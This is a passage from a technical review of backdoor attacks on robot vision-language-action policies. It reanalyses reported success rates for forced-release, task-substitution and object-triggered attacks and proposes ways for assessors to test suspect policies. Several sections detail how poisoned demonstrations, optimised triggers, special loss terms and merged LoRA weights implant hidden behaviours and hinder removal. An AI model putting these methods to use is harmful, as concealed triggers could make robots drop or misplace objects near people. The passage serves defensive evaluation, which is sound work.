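Xu and colleagues report that the trigger opens the gripper within 25 control steps at 500 Hz, or 0.05 seconds. Twenty-five steps may sound like many chances for the policy to respond, but these are steps of the physics simulation. Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-RIG*, give the rate at which LIBERO policies normally send actions as 20 Hz. The documentation page robosuite's *Robot*, for the software on which LIBERO runs, has the same default and defines it as the setting for how much simulated time passes between actions. The window is therefore

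$$25 \times 2\ \text{ms} = 50\ \text{ms} = \frac{1}{20\ \text{Hz}}$$

which is exactly one policy action.

*DropVLA* reports an ASR of over 98%, which is hard to reconcile with action chunks. If OpenVLA-OFT carries out all eight actions before it processes a new image, it makes a prediction every 400 ms. A trigger that appears at a random point in a chunk would then be followed by a new prediction within 50 ms only one time in eight, so the ASR could not go much above 12.5%. Either the tests called the policy more often than every 400 ms, or the trigger must have appeared just before a prediction. *DropVLA* doesn't state how often the policy made predictions during the tests.

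The paper's first version also lists average latencies of 7 to 9 ms for the vision-only attacks, counting only the runs in which the attack succeeded. These latencies are shorter than a single action and probably measure how quickly the simulated fingers lose their grip once the command arrives, since an object can start to fall well before the gripper is fully open.

All of these times are simulated and exclude computing time. In *OA-WAM* (2026), which describes another robot policy, the simulator waits for each prediction. Each prediction after the first takes about 593 ms to compute and covers 800 ms of movement. *Urgent Actions Go First* (2026) deals with the mismatch between simulated and real time by allotting each action a fixed 50 ms, however long the simulator really takes. *LIBERO-LQ* points out that a physical robot keeps carrying out earlier commands while the network computes,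 and that the usual tests ignore this.

For a deployed robot, the delay between the trigger and the release has three parts:

$$t_{\text{release}} = t_{\text{wait}} + t_{\text{compute}} + t_{\text{fingers}}$$

Here $t_{\text{wait}}$ is the time until the next prediction starts, $t_{\text{compute}}$ is the time the prediction takes, and $t_{\text{fingers}}$ is the time the gripper needs to let go. With *OA-WAM*'s figures, if the robot finishes each chunk before it starts the next prediction, the average wait is 400 ms and the prediction takes another 593 ms. The fingers therefore start to move after about a second, or 20 times the window in *DropVLA*. A hand moving at 20 cm a second would travel 20 cm in that time. An attacker could allow for a constant delay, but the wait varies from run to run, so the object would not always fall in the same place.

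The short window can also make an attack look weaker than it is. If the policy opens the gripper after 300 ms, the robot still drops the bowl, but the attack fails a 50 ms test. It is therefore worth reporting both how often the gripper opened at all and how long it took.

### Which runs the score leaves out

The trigger comes on only after the arm has lifted something, so runs in which the arm fails to grasp the object don't test the backdoor. Xu and colleagues exclude these runs from the ASR. This is reasonable, since counting them as failed attacks would attribute the policy's grasping failures to the backdoor. But the ASR then measures the chance of a forced release given a successful grasp. If the arm grasps the object in 70% of runs and then releases it in 96% of those, the trigger causes a drop in 67% of all runs. The exclusion would also hide any damage that the poisoning did to grasping,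 so the number of excluded runs should appear next to the ASR.

The rule matters most in the transfer tests. Xu and colleagues' backdoor reached an attack success rate of 96.27% when transferred to LIBERO-Goal. Their abstract lists another transfer result of 99.09%, and 0.72% for a text-only trigger. No whole number of releases out of 200 episodes, or out of the 600 from three seeds, gives 96.27%. If the transfer tests were the same size as the main ones, the reported rate must leave out some runs.

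Li and colleagues re-ran the attack, which they call by its old name, TabVLA, and measured lower scores on LIBERO-Goal. For OpenVLA, they report 88% with the visual trigger, 78% with the text trigger and 80% with both, compared with 100% on the other three suites. They attribute the lower scores to tasks in LIBERO-Goal that never require the robot to release anything. If Xu and colleagues' rule removed such tasks from the count, that could explain much of the gap between the two papers.

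The re-run covered OpenVLA, SpatialVLA and π0-fast, and seems to reverse the ranking of the triggers. The text trigger averaged 94.92%, both triggers together 93.5%, and the visual trigger 88.25%. Most of the difference comes from SpatialVLA, where the visual trigger averaged 73.75% and the text trigger 95%. On OpenVLA the visual trigger was slightly ahead. The re-run used a 4% poisoning rate, and *DropVLA*'s text trigger also worked perfectly at a 5% poisoning rate, so the papers' results are closer than their averages suggest.

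The re-run is not independent confirmation, because all four people who wrote *DropVLA* also worked on *AttackVLA*. Li and colleagues also score the attack differently, counting the trials in which the arm stays still throughout. This is an odd measure for an attack that opens the gripper while the arm is moving.

### The result on a real arm

The attack was much less reliable on a physical robot. Xu and colleagues tested it on a Franka arm running π0-fast, with a poisoning rate of 4%. It succeeded in 40 of 200 trials (20%), so the true rate is probably between 15% and 26%. *AttackVLA* also reports 20% for TabVLA, again using its static-arm measure, and shows the arm letting go of a piece of fried chicken halfway through the task. The trigger was a blue cube.

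Xu and colleagues attribute the weaker effect to the trigger moving relative to the camera, which shifts its place in the image. This fits their position tests, in which a trigger in the wrong place did almost nothing. The change of model is a less likely cause, because π0-fast responded to the visual trigger 94% of the time in Li and colleagues' simulations. But the real-world test also replaced a flat red dot with a solid cube and simulated images with real ones, and either change could have weakened the effect. Researchers could test the explanation by keeping the cube at a fixed place in the image and seeing whether the success rate recovers.

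A low attack success rate on a real arm is only partly reassuring. An attacker might make the policy less sensitive to drift by placing the trigger at many positions in the poisoned episodes, though this would probably take more than one episode. Even a robot that releases its load in only one of every five triggered runs is dangerous if it carries anything hot or sharp.

### Applying triggers at critical moments

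The easiest test to run needs no robot. An assessor can take stored camera images from the middle of a carry, add a candidate trigger, run the policy once on each image and read the gripper commands it predicts. Testing 200 images with 25 trigger positions takes 5,000 predictions, or about half an hour at the original OpenVLA's speed of roughly three a second. The assessor should also run the same images through an untampered control policy. The assessor has to supply the candidate triggers, because Xu and colleagues tried to reconstruct a trigger from the policy itself and got no stable results.

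The gripper commands need a separate comparison. *FlipVLA* compares a tampered model's output with the original by averaging the absolute difference over all 56 numbers in a chunk, and treats 0.05 as the level at which damage becomes possible. On a scale from 0 to 1, fully flipping one gripper command changes this average by only 1/56, or 0.018, and flipping all eight changes it by only 0.14. Small differences in the other numbers could easily hide a forced release, but it would be obvious in a plot of the gripper commands alone.

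Runs with a moving arm come next, in simulation and then on the robot. Showing the trigger from the first image, as in a test for plain failure, could hide the effect here, because a policy that keeps its gripper open from the start never picks anything up and just looks broken. The assessor should also bring the trigger in at the moments when a wrong command would do most harm:

- just after the fingers close on the object
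- while the arm is lifting it
- halfway to the destination
- before the grasp, when the harmful command would be to close too early

Each test needs several repetitions, with the trigger starting at different points within an action chunk. The log should contain the time the trigger appeared, the time of every prediction, all the gripper commands in each chunk, the gap between the fingers and the height of the object. The assessor can then separate the wait for a new prediction from the computing time and the time the fingers take to move.

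A test for a trigger that forces the gripper open counts the open commands logged while the object is off the table and not yet at its destination. Task success is a poor substitute for this count, because LIBERO records a success even if the arm drops the bowl, picks it up again and delivers it. Xu and colleagues found that their triggered policies did not close the gripper again, but another attack might open it only briefly.

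Testers can also use the log to tell a forced release from a slip. Worn gripper pads can make a robot drop things without a backdoor, but the recorded command is still to keep the gripper closed. When Cui and colleagues wore down or enlarged the gripper's simulated pads, OpenVLA-OFT's average success fell from 96.6% to 87.2%. The robot should also run at its usual control rate during the test, because slowing the arm to get a clearer recording may cause other failures. In the same benchmark, running LIBERO policies at five rates other than 20 Hz cut OpenVLA-OFT's average success to 66.1%.

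An effect as strong as the one in simulation shows up within about ten runs. To detect an effect as weak as the one on the Franka arm, an assessor would need about 60 triggered runs on the suspect policy and 60 on the control for an 80% chance of distinguishing a 20% release rate from an ordinary rate of 3.5%. Each combination of trigger, position and moment needs this many runs, so it helps to narrow down the combinations with stored images first.

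## Testing for a trigger that substitutes another task

A robot can drop a bowl after one wrong command. But a backdoor that makes it put a cup on a plate, when the instruction asks for something else, has to produce a few hundred suitable commands in a row.

### Why a whole task is harder to implant

The policy has to approach the right object, grasp it, carry it and place it. As an illustration, suppose that each of these four stages succeeds 90% of the time once the stage before it has succeeded. The share of runs that complete the attacker's task is then

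$$0.9^4 \approx 0.66$$

or about 66%. For 90% of runs to succeed, each stage would have to work about 97.4% of the time.

Compounding errors make it harder for an attacker to get the robot to complete a substitute task, though they help an attacker who only wants it to fail. *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (2025), which describes the winning entry in a household-robot competition, reports that the training data contains only successful demonstrations, with no examples of recovering from errors. A handful of poisoned demonstrations gives the policy even less to learn from.

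Longer tasks make the problem worse. Suppose that at each of $H$ steps the policy has a small probability $\varepsilon$ of making a mistake it can't recover from. A mistake at step $t$ spoils the remaining $H-t$ steps, so the expected number of spoiled steps is roughly

$$\varepsilon \sum_{t=1}^{H} (H-t) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\varepsilon H^2$$

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that when a policy copies an expert who always acts the same way in the same state, the loss in performance is at most proportional to $|\mathcal{S}|H^2/N$, where $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of possible states, $H$ is the length of the task, and $N$ is the number of demonstrations. Doubling the length of the task makes this limit four times as large, and the paper calls the $H^2$ factor error compounding. With five demonstrations instead of 495, the limit is 99 times as large.

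The theorem covers the worst case and assumes a learner with no prior training. A VLA has already been trained to grasp and carry objects, so an attacker can make the substitute task easier to learn by choosing one that resembles the normal tasks.

### BackdoorVLA: replacing the whole demonstration

*AttackVLA*, a benchmark by Li and colleagues, includes a task-level attack called BackdoorVLA. Its trigger has two parts, a popcorn container in the scene and the word "magic" between asterisks in the instruction. In 4% of the demonstrations, the attacker adds both and replaces the entire recorded action sequence with another one, picked at random from the same LIBERO suite. Ordinary training on the mixed data then implants the backdoor, so the attacker should need access only to the data.

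The targeted ASR is the share of triggered runs in which the robot carries out the attacker's sequence. The table shows it next to the same policy's clean success rate, both as percentages.

| Suite | OpenVLA, clean | OpenVLA, targeted ASR | SpatialVLA, clean | SpatialVLA, targeted ASR | π0-fast, clean | π0-fast, targeted ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Object | 88.0 | 100 | 76.0 | 87.8 | 83.0 | 56.7 |
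| LIBERO-Spatial | 92.7 | 90.0 | 78.0 | 53.3 | 90.0 | 82.2 |
| LIBERO-Goal | 93.2 | 92.2 | 71.0 | 44.4 | 74.0 | 10.0 |
| LIBERO-10 | 76.6 | 19.2 | 19.0 | 21.0 | 55.0 | 44.0 |
| Average | 87.6 | 75.4 | 61.0 | 51.6 | 75.5 | 48.2 |

The paper's headline figure of 58.4% is the average of the twelve targeted scores. The abstract also reports that the attack reached 100% on selected tasks, as it did against OpenVLA on LIBERO-Object. The π0-fast scores average 48.2%, but the introduction gives 43%. The lower figure matches the paper's separate results on poisoning rates, where π0-fast has lower scores on two suites, and would reduce the overall average to 56.7%.

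A low targeted ASR may only mean that the policy is weak. SpatialVLA completes only 19% of LIBERO-10 episodes without the trigger, so it could hardly score much above 21% on the attacker's task. OpenVLA's 19.2% on the same suite needs another explanation, because OpenVLA completes 76.6% of episodes without the trigger. Li and colleagues suggest that the poisoned examples leave many situations uncovered because LIBERO-10 has varied tasks with few demonstrations of each. Their tests at higher poisoning rates support this, since OpenVLA's targeted ASR on LIBERO-10 rose from 7.8% at a 2% poisoning rate to 49.4% at 10%.

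LIBERO-Goal poses a different problem because its scene is fixed, so the policy has to learn its goal from the instruction. OpenVLA's targeted ASR on this suite was 5.3% with only the popcorn container as a trigger, but 100% with only the trigger word. The policy had probably learned to follow the instruction so closely that the container had little effect. This can't be the whole explanation, because π0-fast stayed below 12% on this suite with every version of the trigger.

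Li and colleagues tested BackdoorVLA on a real Franka arm running π0-fast. They trained two policies, one to put a piece of fried chicken in a rubbish can and one to put it on a plate. A blue cube replaced the popcorn container. The targeted attack success rate was 50%, which is high given that the arm completed its normal task only 60% of the time.

BackdoorVLA's score is also well above the 20% that TabVLA's forced release reached on the same arm, even though letting go is a much simpler behaviour. BackdoorVLA's trigger included a word, which stays the same when the camera's view changes, and this may have helped it succeed despite the harder task. The two scores also use different definitions of success, so the real gap may be smaller.

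The paper is inconsistent about how much the trigger had to change. The text gives the normal task as "put the blue cup on the plate", but in the pictures the arm normally puts the chicken in the can and, when triggered, puts it on the plate instead. The pictured substitution is much easier because the approach and grasp stay the same and only the destination changes. An assessor should check which stages of the task a trigger changes before comparing two results.

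### Earlier attacks under the same protocol

Li and colleagues also ran eight earlier attacks on the same models and tasks. Six of them work on untampered models, and most of these were much less effective on models other than OpenVLA. An attack that alters the camera image to freeze the arm scored 95.4% on OpenVLA, 73.3% on SpatialVLA and 59.8% on π0-fast. Another, which adds specially computed words to the instruction, scored 79.1%, 6.9% and 0% on the same three models. *BadVLA*'s backdoor remained effective on all three, presumably because the attacker trains it into each one.

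None of the eight attacks was scored on completing a different task. The benchmark lists their failed-task and static-arm scores beside BackdoorVLA's targeted scores under the same label, "ASR". Someone skimming the results could conclude that TabVLA, with 97% on OpenVLA, is a better attack than BackdoorVLA, with 75.4%.

Attack names can also be misleading. A patch attack called the "Targeted Manipulation Attack" scored 100% on OpenVLA and 42.5% on the real arm, but both scores measure only how often the task failed.

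### Why five poisoned demonstrations are normally too few

*Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* reduced the poisoned share of demonstrations to 1%. For LIBERO-Spatial, this meant replacing five of 500 demonstrations with ones in which the robot picks up a cup and puts it on the plate, while keeping the instruction the same. The cup is both the trigger and the object the robot picks up, so it indicates where the robot should go as well as when to switch tasks.

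*DropVLA* needed only one poisoned episode to implant a forced release in the same suite, but with ordinary training, five episodes rarely implanted a whole task. At this poisoning rate, the paper re-ran BackdoorVLA and GoBA, which uses physical objects to redirect the robot to another goal. Targeted ASRs averaged 15.5% for BackdoorVLA and 13.0% for GoBA.

Training changes the weights in small steps, each based on a batch of examples. The re-runs on OpenVLA-OFT used batches of eight. If 1% of the examples are poisoned, the chance that a batch contains none of them is

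$$0.99^8 \approx 92\%$$

so roughly twelve entirely clean batches go by for each one with a poisoned example. Those clean batches can also undo what the poisoned example changed. The paper compared the gradients of clean and poisoned examples, meaning the directions in which each would move the weights. In ordinary training the two conflicted 68% of the time, so a step that improved one behaviour tended to damage the other.

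BackdoorVLA scored 61% on OpenVLA at a 2% poisoning rate in Li and colleagues' tests, but 10.6% at a 1% rate in the re-run. The lower poisoning rate probably explains only part of the drop. Li and colleagues took each substitute sequence from the suite, so the clean demonstrations may already have taught the policy those movements. In the re-run, the policy had to learn to handle a cup from five demonstrations.

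### An optimised trigger and separate updates

The attack in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* first makes the trigger, a cup, more effective. With the policy frozen, the attacker adjusts the cup's surface pattern, position and size, using a renderer that lets the attacker calculate how each change affects the policy's output. Some adjustments shift the policy's attention (the weight it gives to each part of its input) from the object in the instruction to the cup. Others reduce the influence of the words that name that object while keeping the influence of "pick" and "place". The attacker also adjusts the cup to bring the predicted movements closer to those in the poisoned demonstrations.

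On OpenVLA-OFT in LIBERO-Spatial, optimising the trigger raised the targeted ASR from 20.4% to 86.4%. The clean success rate was 95.2% with either trigger.

The attacker then fine-tunes the policy with two LoRA corrections instead of the usual one. Clean demonstrations update only the first and poisoned demonstrations update only the second, but both are active whenever the model runs. The attacker also modifies updates from the poisoned data that would damage normal behaviour. Finally, the attacker merges both corrections into the model's ordinary weights, so a defender has no separate component to remove. The full method achieved a targeted ASR of 86.4% and a clean success rate of 95.2%, compared with 68.8% and 89.2% for the optimised trigger with a single shared correction.

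This attack requires much more than data-only access. The paper assumes "white-box offline adaptation", in which the attacker has the model's weights and runs the fine-tuning.

Part of the method could still work against a laboratory that fine-tunes with its own code. An attacker could optimise a trigger on a public base model and then contribute five demonstrations to a shared dataset. The 68.8% result is a rough estimate of how well this might work, but it is probably too high, because the fine-tuning in that test may have kept the extra terms that steer the policy's attention.

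The table compares the three attacks at a 1% poisoning rate. Each pair of numbers is the clean success rate followed by the targeted ASR, both percentages averaged over four LIBERO suites.

| Model | Untampered | GoBA | BackdoorVLA | *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 / 0 | 69.1 / 7.7 | 68.4 / 10.6 | 72.2 / 75.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 / 0 | 81.5 / 17.2 | 81.3 / 16.8 | 93.2 / 79.0 |
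| π0 | 94.2 / 0 | 89.8 / 13.3 | 85.9 / 17.9 | 91.1 / 78.3 |
| π0.5 | 96.9 / 0 | 89.4 / 13.9 | 90.6 / 16.6 | 93.2 / 80.3 |

The new attack's average of 78.2% is about five times that of the better baseline, and the ratio is higher on LIBERO-Long, at 68.6% against 8.1%. However, the comparison of clean success rates isn't entirely fair. On OpenVLA-OFT, the new attack started from a policy already trained at length on clean demonstrations, whereas the supplement describes GoBA and BackdoorVLA as starting from the base OpenVLA weights with an untrained action decoder. This shorter training may partly explain why GoBA's clean success rate on LIBERO-Long is 58.2%, compared with 94.5% for an untampered policy. The untampered rates also come from other publications, whose test conditions may differ.

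### Where the substituted task breaks down

*Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* also recorded how far the robot got in each triggered run on LIBERO-Spatial. The robot almost always approached the cup under all three attacks, so the weaker attacks failed for some reason other than the policy ignoring the trigger.

On OpenVLA-OFT, GoBA's success rate fell 49.8 percentage points between lifting the cup and releasing it. BackdoorVLA's fell 45 points between releasing the cup and placing it stably, ending at 14.8%. Under BackdoorVLA, the robot must therefore have picked up and released the cup in about 60% of runs, usually without leaving it properly on the plate. That might be enough for an attacker who only wanted the cup moved. The new attack's success rate was 90.2% at release and 86.4% at the end.

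The real-arm test used π0.5 on a six-joint AgileX PiPER arm, with two poisoned and 200 clean demonstrations for each of four tasks. The trigger was an extra blue cup on the table, and the attack was meant to make the robot put that cup on a white plate. The robot did so in 46 of 80 triggered runs (57.5%), so the true rate is probably between 47% and 68%. It failed the original task in 72 of the 80 runs. Without the trigger, the tampered policy succeeded in 60% of runs and an untampered one in 62.5%.

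The hardest normal task was to put a toy apple in a bowl and then put the bowl in a tray. The tampered policy completed it in only 30% of runs without the trigger, but with the trigger it completed the attacker's task of placing one cup in 70%. The attacker's task was easier because it didn't require two actions in sequence, so a low success rate without the trigger doesn't show that a policy can't carry out a substituted task.

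### TrapVLA: choosing how the task fails

The attacker in *TrapVLA* keeps the original task but chooses the mistake that ruins it. The paper implants four kinds of failure in the same policy, each with its own innocuous phrase at the start of the instruction as the trigger:

- Early close: the gripper closes before it reaches the object.
- Grasp deviation: the hand moves to a point a set distance from the object and tries to grasp there.
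- Early open: the gripper releases the object before reaching its destination.
- Release deviation: the hand carries the object to a point a set distance from the destination and releases it there.

All four look like ordinary robot errors, so an operator would have little reason to suspect an attack. An attacker could also use a fixed offset to make the robot put an object down on the edge of a table every time.

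Most of each poisoned demonstration is identical to a normal one. In the paper's example, the attacker changes only the 23 actions from step 121 to step 143, while the trigger phrase is present throughout. For most of the episode, the policy therefore learns that the phrase makes no difference, and it may end up ignoring it. *DropVLA*'s relabelling addresses a separate problem, contradictory labels in overlapping action chunks.

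*TrapVLA* trains the policy directly on the difference that the trigger should make. The attacker pairs each normal moment with the same moment in a poisoned demonstration. Let $a$ be the normal action chunk and $a^*$ the attacker's version, and let $\hat{a}$ and $\hat{a}^*$ be the policy's predictions without and with the trigger. An extra term in the loss compares the two differences:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{diff}} = \begin{cases} \lVert (a^*-a) - (\hat{a}^*-\hat{a}) \rVert_1 & \text{where the attacker changed the actions} \\ \max\left(\lVert \hat{a}^*-\hat{a} \rVert_1 - \epsilon,\ 0\right) & \text{elsewhere} \end{cases}$$

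$\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values. The first line trains the trigger to shift the prediction by exactly the amount the attacker wants during the 23 changed steps. The second line penalises any effect the trigger has at other times if it exceeds a small tolerance $\epsilon$. This method requires training access because the attacker has to change the loss function.

The extra term made a large difference on OpenVLA-OFT. With ordinary training on the poisoned data, early opening occurred as intended in less than 2% of triggered runs on every suite. With *TrapVLA*, the rate was 95.6% to 99.4%. Ordinary training did much better at shifting the position of a grasp, succeeding in 51.6% to 97.4% of triggered runs.

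On π0.5, ordinary training worked almost as well as *TrapVLA*. The paper suggests that this model's separate action expert makes it easier to learn distinct normal and triggered movements. An assessor therefore shouldn't assume that this kind of backdoor always requires specialised training.

On a real six-joint arm running π0.5, the policy made the intended mistake in 93.3% to 100% of triggered runs, with 30 runs for each kind of failure and each of two tasks. Both real-arm results for substituted tasks were much lower. Both the trigger and the aim favoured the attacker here, because a trigger in the wording doesn't depend on the camera and the robot only has to depart briefly from its normal behaviour.

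*TrapVLA* measures whether the intended failure occurred with a configured attack success rate (C-ASR). It finds the first moment $t^*$ at which the gripper closes, for the two grasping failures, or opens, for the two releasing failures. It then compares the hand's position $e_{t^*}$ with that of the object or destination, $e_{\text{target}}$. The run counts as a success for the attacker if

$$\lVert (e_{t^*} - e_{\text{target}}) - \Delta \rVert_1 < 0.03$$

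where $\Delta$ is the offset that the attacker chose. If the positions are in metres, as is usual in LIBERO, the errors along the three axes must add up to less than 3 cm.

This measure is much more informative than counting failures, but it checks only where the gripper first opened or closed. If the robot missed the object by the intended distance, then tried again and completed the task, the run would still count as a successful attack. The paper's results also don't include C-ASR for untampered policies. That would be a useful control, because if the chosen offset were small, some ordinary grasps would fall within the tolerance.

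The paper's combined score, AVE, is the average of the C-ASR and the share of clean performance that the tampered policy keeps. A trigger that had no effect would therefore score 50 if the policy kept all its clean performance. In the real-arm test with an eggplant, a comparison attack modelled on *DropVLA* had an AVE of 52.3, although its four C-ASRs averaged 15%. As with *BadVLA*'s formula, an assessor needs the separate numbers.

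### Scoring a substituted task

Before the first run, the assessor should write down the wrong outcome as a condition that someone else could check, including which object moves, where it ends up and how long it must stay there. In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, for example, the cup must touch the plate but not the table or the gripper, and it must be nearly motionless within 5.2 cm of the plate's centre. These conditions must all hold for 12 consecutive steps, or 0.6 seconds at LIBERO's usual rate.

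In LIBERO, the assessor can add these conditions as a second goal and check both goals at every step. The simulator should also keep running after the robot completes the original task, in case it performs the attacker's task afterwards.

*Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows why the definition has to come first. It tests a backdoor on two industrial arms, using a camera-based policy that takes no instructions, and reports that the attack succeeded in 8 to 10 of every 10 triggered runs. The text says the attacks send objects to an incorrect target or place them incorrectly, but the picture captions describe the robot dropping a screw or a roll of solder wire while lifting it. If the counted successes were these drops, the result is evidence that a trigger can force a release, but little evidence that it can substitute another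 task.

Failure and substitution need separate scores. With GoBA on OpenVLA-OFT in LIBERO-Goal, 94.2% of triggered runs failed the original task but only 35.6% completed the attacker's. At least 58.6% of runs therefore completed neither. A results table for a suspect policy could have one column for each of these:

- the share of runs that complete the instructed task
- the share that complete the attacker's task
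- the share that complete neither, with the last stage the robot reached

Recording the stages is in line with *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024), which recommends writing a rubric for each task and filling it in during the test. Recording them may also save time on a real arm. *SPECOLA* (2026), which covers ways of checking robot behaviour against written requirements, cites experiments in which partial credit reduced the number of runs needed to compare two policies.

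Assessors usually don't know what the attacker wants the robot to do, but they can list the harmful things it could do with the objects in the scene, such as putting a knife where a person is about to reach, and write a condition for detecting each one. They should also log which object the gripper touched first, what it picked up and where every object finished. Repeating the same unrequested action is more suspicious than failing in unrelated ways. Watching for strange movements won't be enough, because malicious behaviour can consist of individually plausible actions, as *TMT* (2026) points out.

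The assessor should run an untampered policy with the suspected trigger, as in the test for plain failure, and, in separate runs, explicitly instruct it to do the attacker's task. If it completes the task in only 55% of those separate runs, a targeted ASR of 50% means that the backdoor works nearly every time the robot is capable of the task.

A few runs in which the policy completes an unrequested task can be strong evidence of a backdoor, because an untampered policy hardly ever does such a task by accident. If an untampered policy never does a particular one in 500 triggered runs, its true rate is probably below 0.6%. At that rate, the chance of it doing that task three or more times in 20 runs is less than one in 4,000. This calculation is valid only if the assessor chose the outcome beforehand. If they noticed the pattern in the first 20 runs, they should repeat the test with new runs.

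## Testing objects in the scene as triggers

An ordinary object, such as a mug on the table, is a more practical trigger than a patch of pixels because an attacker only has to enter the room to place it, whereas editing the camera's images requires access to the camera or its computer. The object is also a less predictable trigger, because the camera records it differently in almost every run.

### How a real object varies in the camera image

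An overlaid patch can keep the same size, colour and place in every image. A real object's size in the image depends on its distance from the camera. For a simple camera with focal length $f$, an object of width $W$ at distance $d$ has an image width of

$$w = \frac{fW}{d}$$

If a wrist camera moves from 40 cm to 10 cm away from a mug, the mug becomes four times as wide in the image and covers 16 times the area. Turning the mug can hide its handle, and a different lamp changes its colour. The arm can also block the camera's view of the mug, and if this happens when the policy makes a prediction, the mug has no influence on that action chunk. *BEAT*, which covers backdoors in agents that plan with a vision-language model, describes object triggers as hard to implant because they vary so much with viewpoint and lighting.

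A trigger object can also appear in the scene without the attacker putting it there. A backdoor that responds to any mug from any angle would work reliably for the attacker, but it would soon activate by accident in the user's kitchen. Restricting it to one mug in one place would make accidents rare, but the backdoor might then fail when the attacker needs it.

### GoBA: teaching the robot to pick up the trigger

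*Goal-oriented Backdoor Attack against Vision-Language-Action Models via Physical Objects* (Zhou, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) presents GoBA, an attack in which the attacker has access only to the data. The attacker adds demonstrations to a dataset that other people later use for training.

Human operators recorded 12 triggered demonstrations for each LIBERO task by steering the simulated arm with a 3D mouse, as LIBERO's makers had done. The scene contained an extra object, a box with a toxic-material label, which the operator picked up and put on the right side of the work surface. The written instruction was still the one for the normal task, such as putting a tin of soup in a basket. The actions in these demonstrations therefore match the images but not the instruction.

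The main tests used a nominal poisoning rate of 10%. The paper's allocation rule rounds this down to five triggered demonstrations for every 50 clean ones, or 9.1%.

GoBA's graded measure sorts triggered runs into three levels:

- Level 1, "nothing to do": the arm mostly stays where it is and the gripper touches no object.
- Level 2, "try to do": the gripper touches the trigger object, but the robot fails to pick it up or to put it in the chosen region.
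- Level 3, "success to do": the robot completes the attacker's task.

The table gives the average percentages over three evaluations.

| Model and suite | Clean success, untampered | Clean success, tampered | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, LIBERO-Long | 85.2 | 87.3 | 0.0 | 2.1 | 97.9 |
| π0, LIBERO-Goal | 95.8 | 95.5 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 97.0 |
| π0, LIBERO-Object | 98.8 | 99.1 | 0.0 | 1.9 | 98.1 |
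| π0, LIBERO-Spatial | 96.8 | 97.5 | 0.0 | 4.8 | 95.1 |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Long | 53.7 | 58.9 | 5.9 | 33.0 | 59.6 |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Goal | 79.2 | 80.5 | 2.4 | 40.6 | 53.0 |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Object | 88.4 | 92.9 | 0.7 | 35.3 | 63.1 |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Spatial | 84.7 | 86.0 | 1.1 | 39.7 | 57.9 |

The 97.0% figure in the abstract is the average for π0. OpenVLA completed the attacker's task in only 58.4% of triggered runs, although the attack on it would score 99.6% by *BadVLA*'s formula. In most of the other triggered runs, the gripper touched the box but the robot didn't complete the task. Poor general performance can't fully explain these failures, because the same policy completed 92.9% of its normal LIBERO-Object episodes.

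The levels are much more informative than a failure rate, but they don't cover every outcome. No level fits a run in which the robot touches the instructed object and then fails, or one in which it completes its normal task. Level 2 also uses contact as a sign of intention, so accidentally brushing the gripper against the box counts as an attempt.

All of these tests were in simulation. *TMT* later ran GoBA on a real WidowX arm with π0.5 to evaluate a detector, using 30 runs for each of two tasks.

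### What changing the object did

Zhou and colleagues then varied the attack on OpenVLA in LIBERO-Object, using packaged cookies as the trigger and starting with the behaviour the attack was meant to cause. Level 3 reached 62.3% when the robot had to pick up the cookies and put them in a new place, and 60.1% when it had to put them in the usual basket. When the robot had to move the normal object to the new place instead, level 3 fell to 49.3%, and the gripper touched nothing in 29.6% of runs.

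The lower score is surprising because the last version keeps the normal approach and grasp and changes only the destination. The likely reason is that the cookies no longer mark where the robot should go, so the policy has to connect them with a place elsewhere on the table.

The level-3 rate varied with the packaging. When policies were tested with the packaging they had trained on, the rate was 62.3% for the original design, 66.7% for plain black, 73.1% for random coloured noise and 77.3% for plain white. Zhou and colleagues also swapped the packaging after training. A policy trained on the original design completed the attacker's task in 56.5% of runs with the noise pattern, and the reverse swap gave 48.2%. Plain colours did not transfer in this way.

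Trigger size had "surprisingly little effect", as the paper's abstract puts it, when each policy was tested with the size it had trained on. Level 3 varied only between 47.7% and 54.9% for cookies at 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 1.5 times their original length (0.1%, 12.5%, 100% and 337.5% of their original volume). With other sizes, the backdoor stopped working, except that the original cookies could activate a policy trained on the largest ones (47.9%).

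An attacker can therefore choose almost any size for the trigger object, and an assessor who tests the wrong size may miss the backdoor. Distance could cause the same problem, since cookies half as long look roughly like full-sized ones twice as far away.

The type of object mattered mostly because some objects are harder to grasp. Operators found mugs the easiest and knives the hardest. With a knife as the trigger, the robot completed the attacker's task in 25.6% of runs and touched the knife without completing the task in another 59.0%, and both outcomes could endanger people nearby.

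Extra copies of the trigger weakened the attack. A second packet of cookies far from the first lowered the level 3 rate from 62.3% to 55.0%, and adding a third close to the first lowered it to 27.2%. The arm sometimes moved back and forth between packets, or picked one up and then stopped. Testers who put several copies on the table to save time could therefore miss a backdoor.

### FlowHijack: an inverted cup or a bag in the background

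GoBA needs an extra object on the table. *FlowHijack* (An, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses triggers that would attract less attention. Some depend on the state of an object already in the scene, such as an inverted cup or an open drawer. Others are background features, such as a potted plant or a person in a plaid shirt. The attacker has access to training and publishes the tampered model as an improved version.

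The attack targets π0, whose flow-matching network normally learns the direction $A-\epsilon$ from noise $\epsilon$ to demonstrated actions $A$. Training mixes the two into $A^{\tau}$, where $\tau$ is the share of actions, from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the finished block). For an observation $o^{+}$ that contains the trigger, the attacker substitutes a harmful block $A^{*}$ for $A$ and adds another loss:

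$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BD}} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert v_\theta(A^{\tau}, o^{+}, \tau) - (A^{*}-\epsilon)\big\rVert^2, \qquad 0 \le \tau \le \tau_0$$

Here $v_\theta$ is the direction the network predicts. The limit $\tau_0$ restricts the attack to the early steps, which set the overall course of the movement. The later steps refine it.

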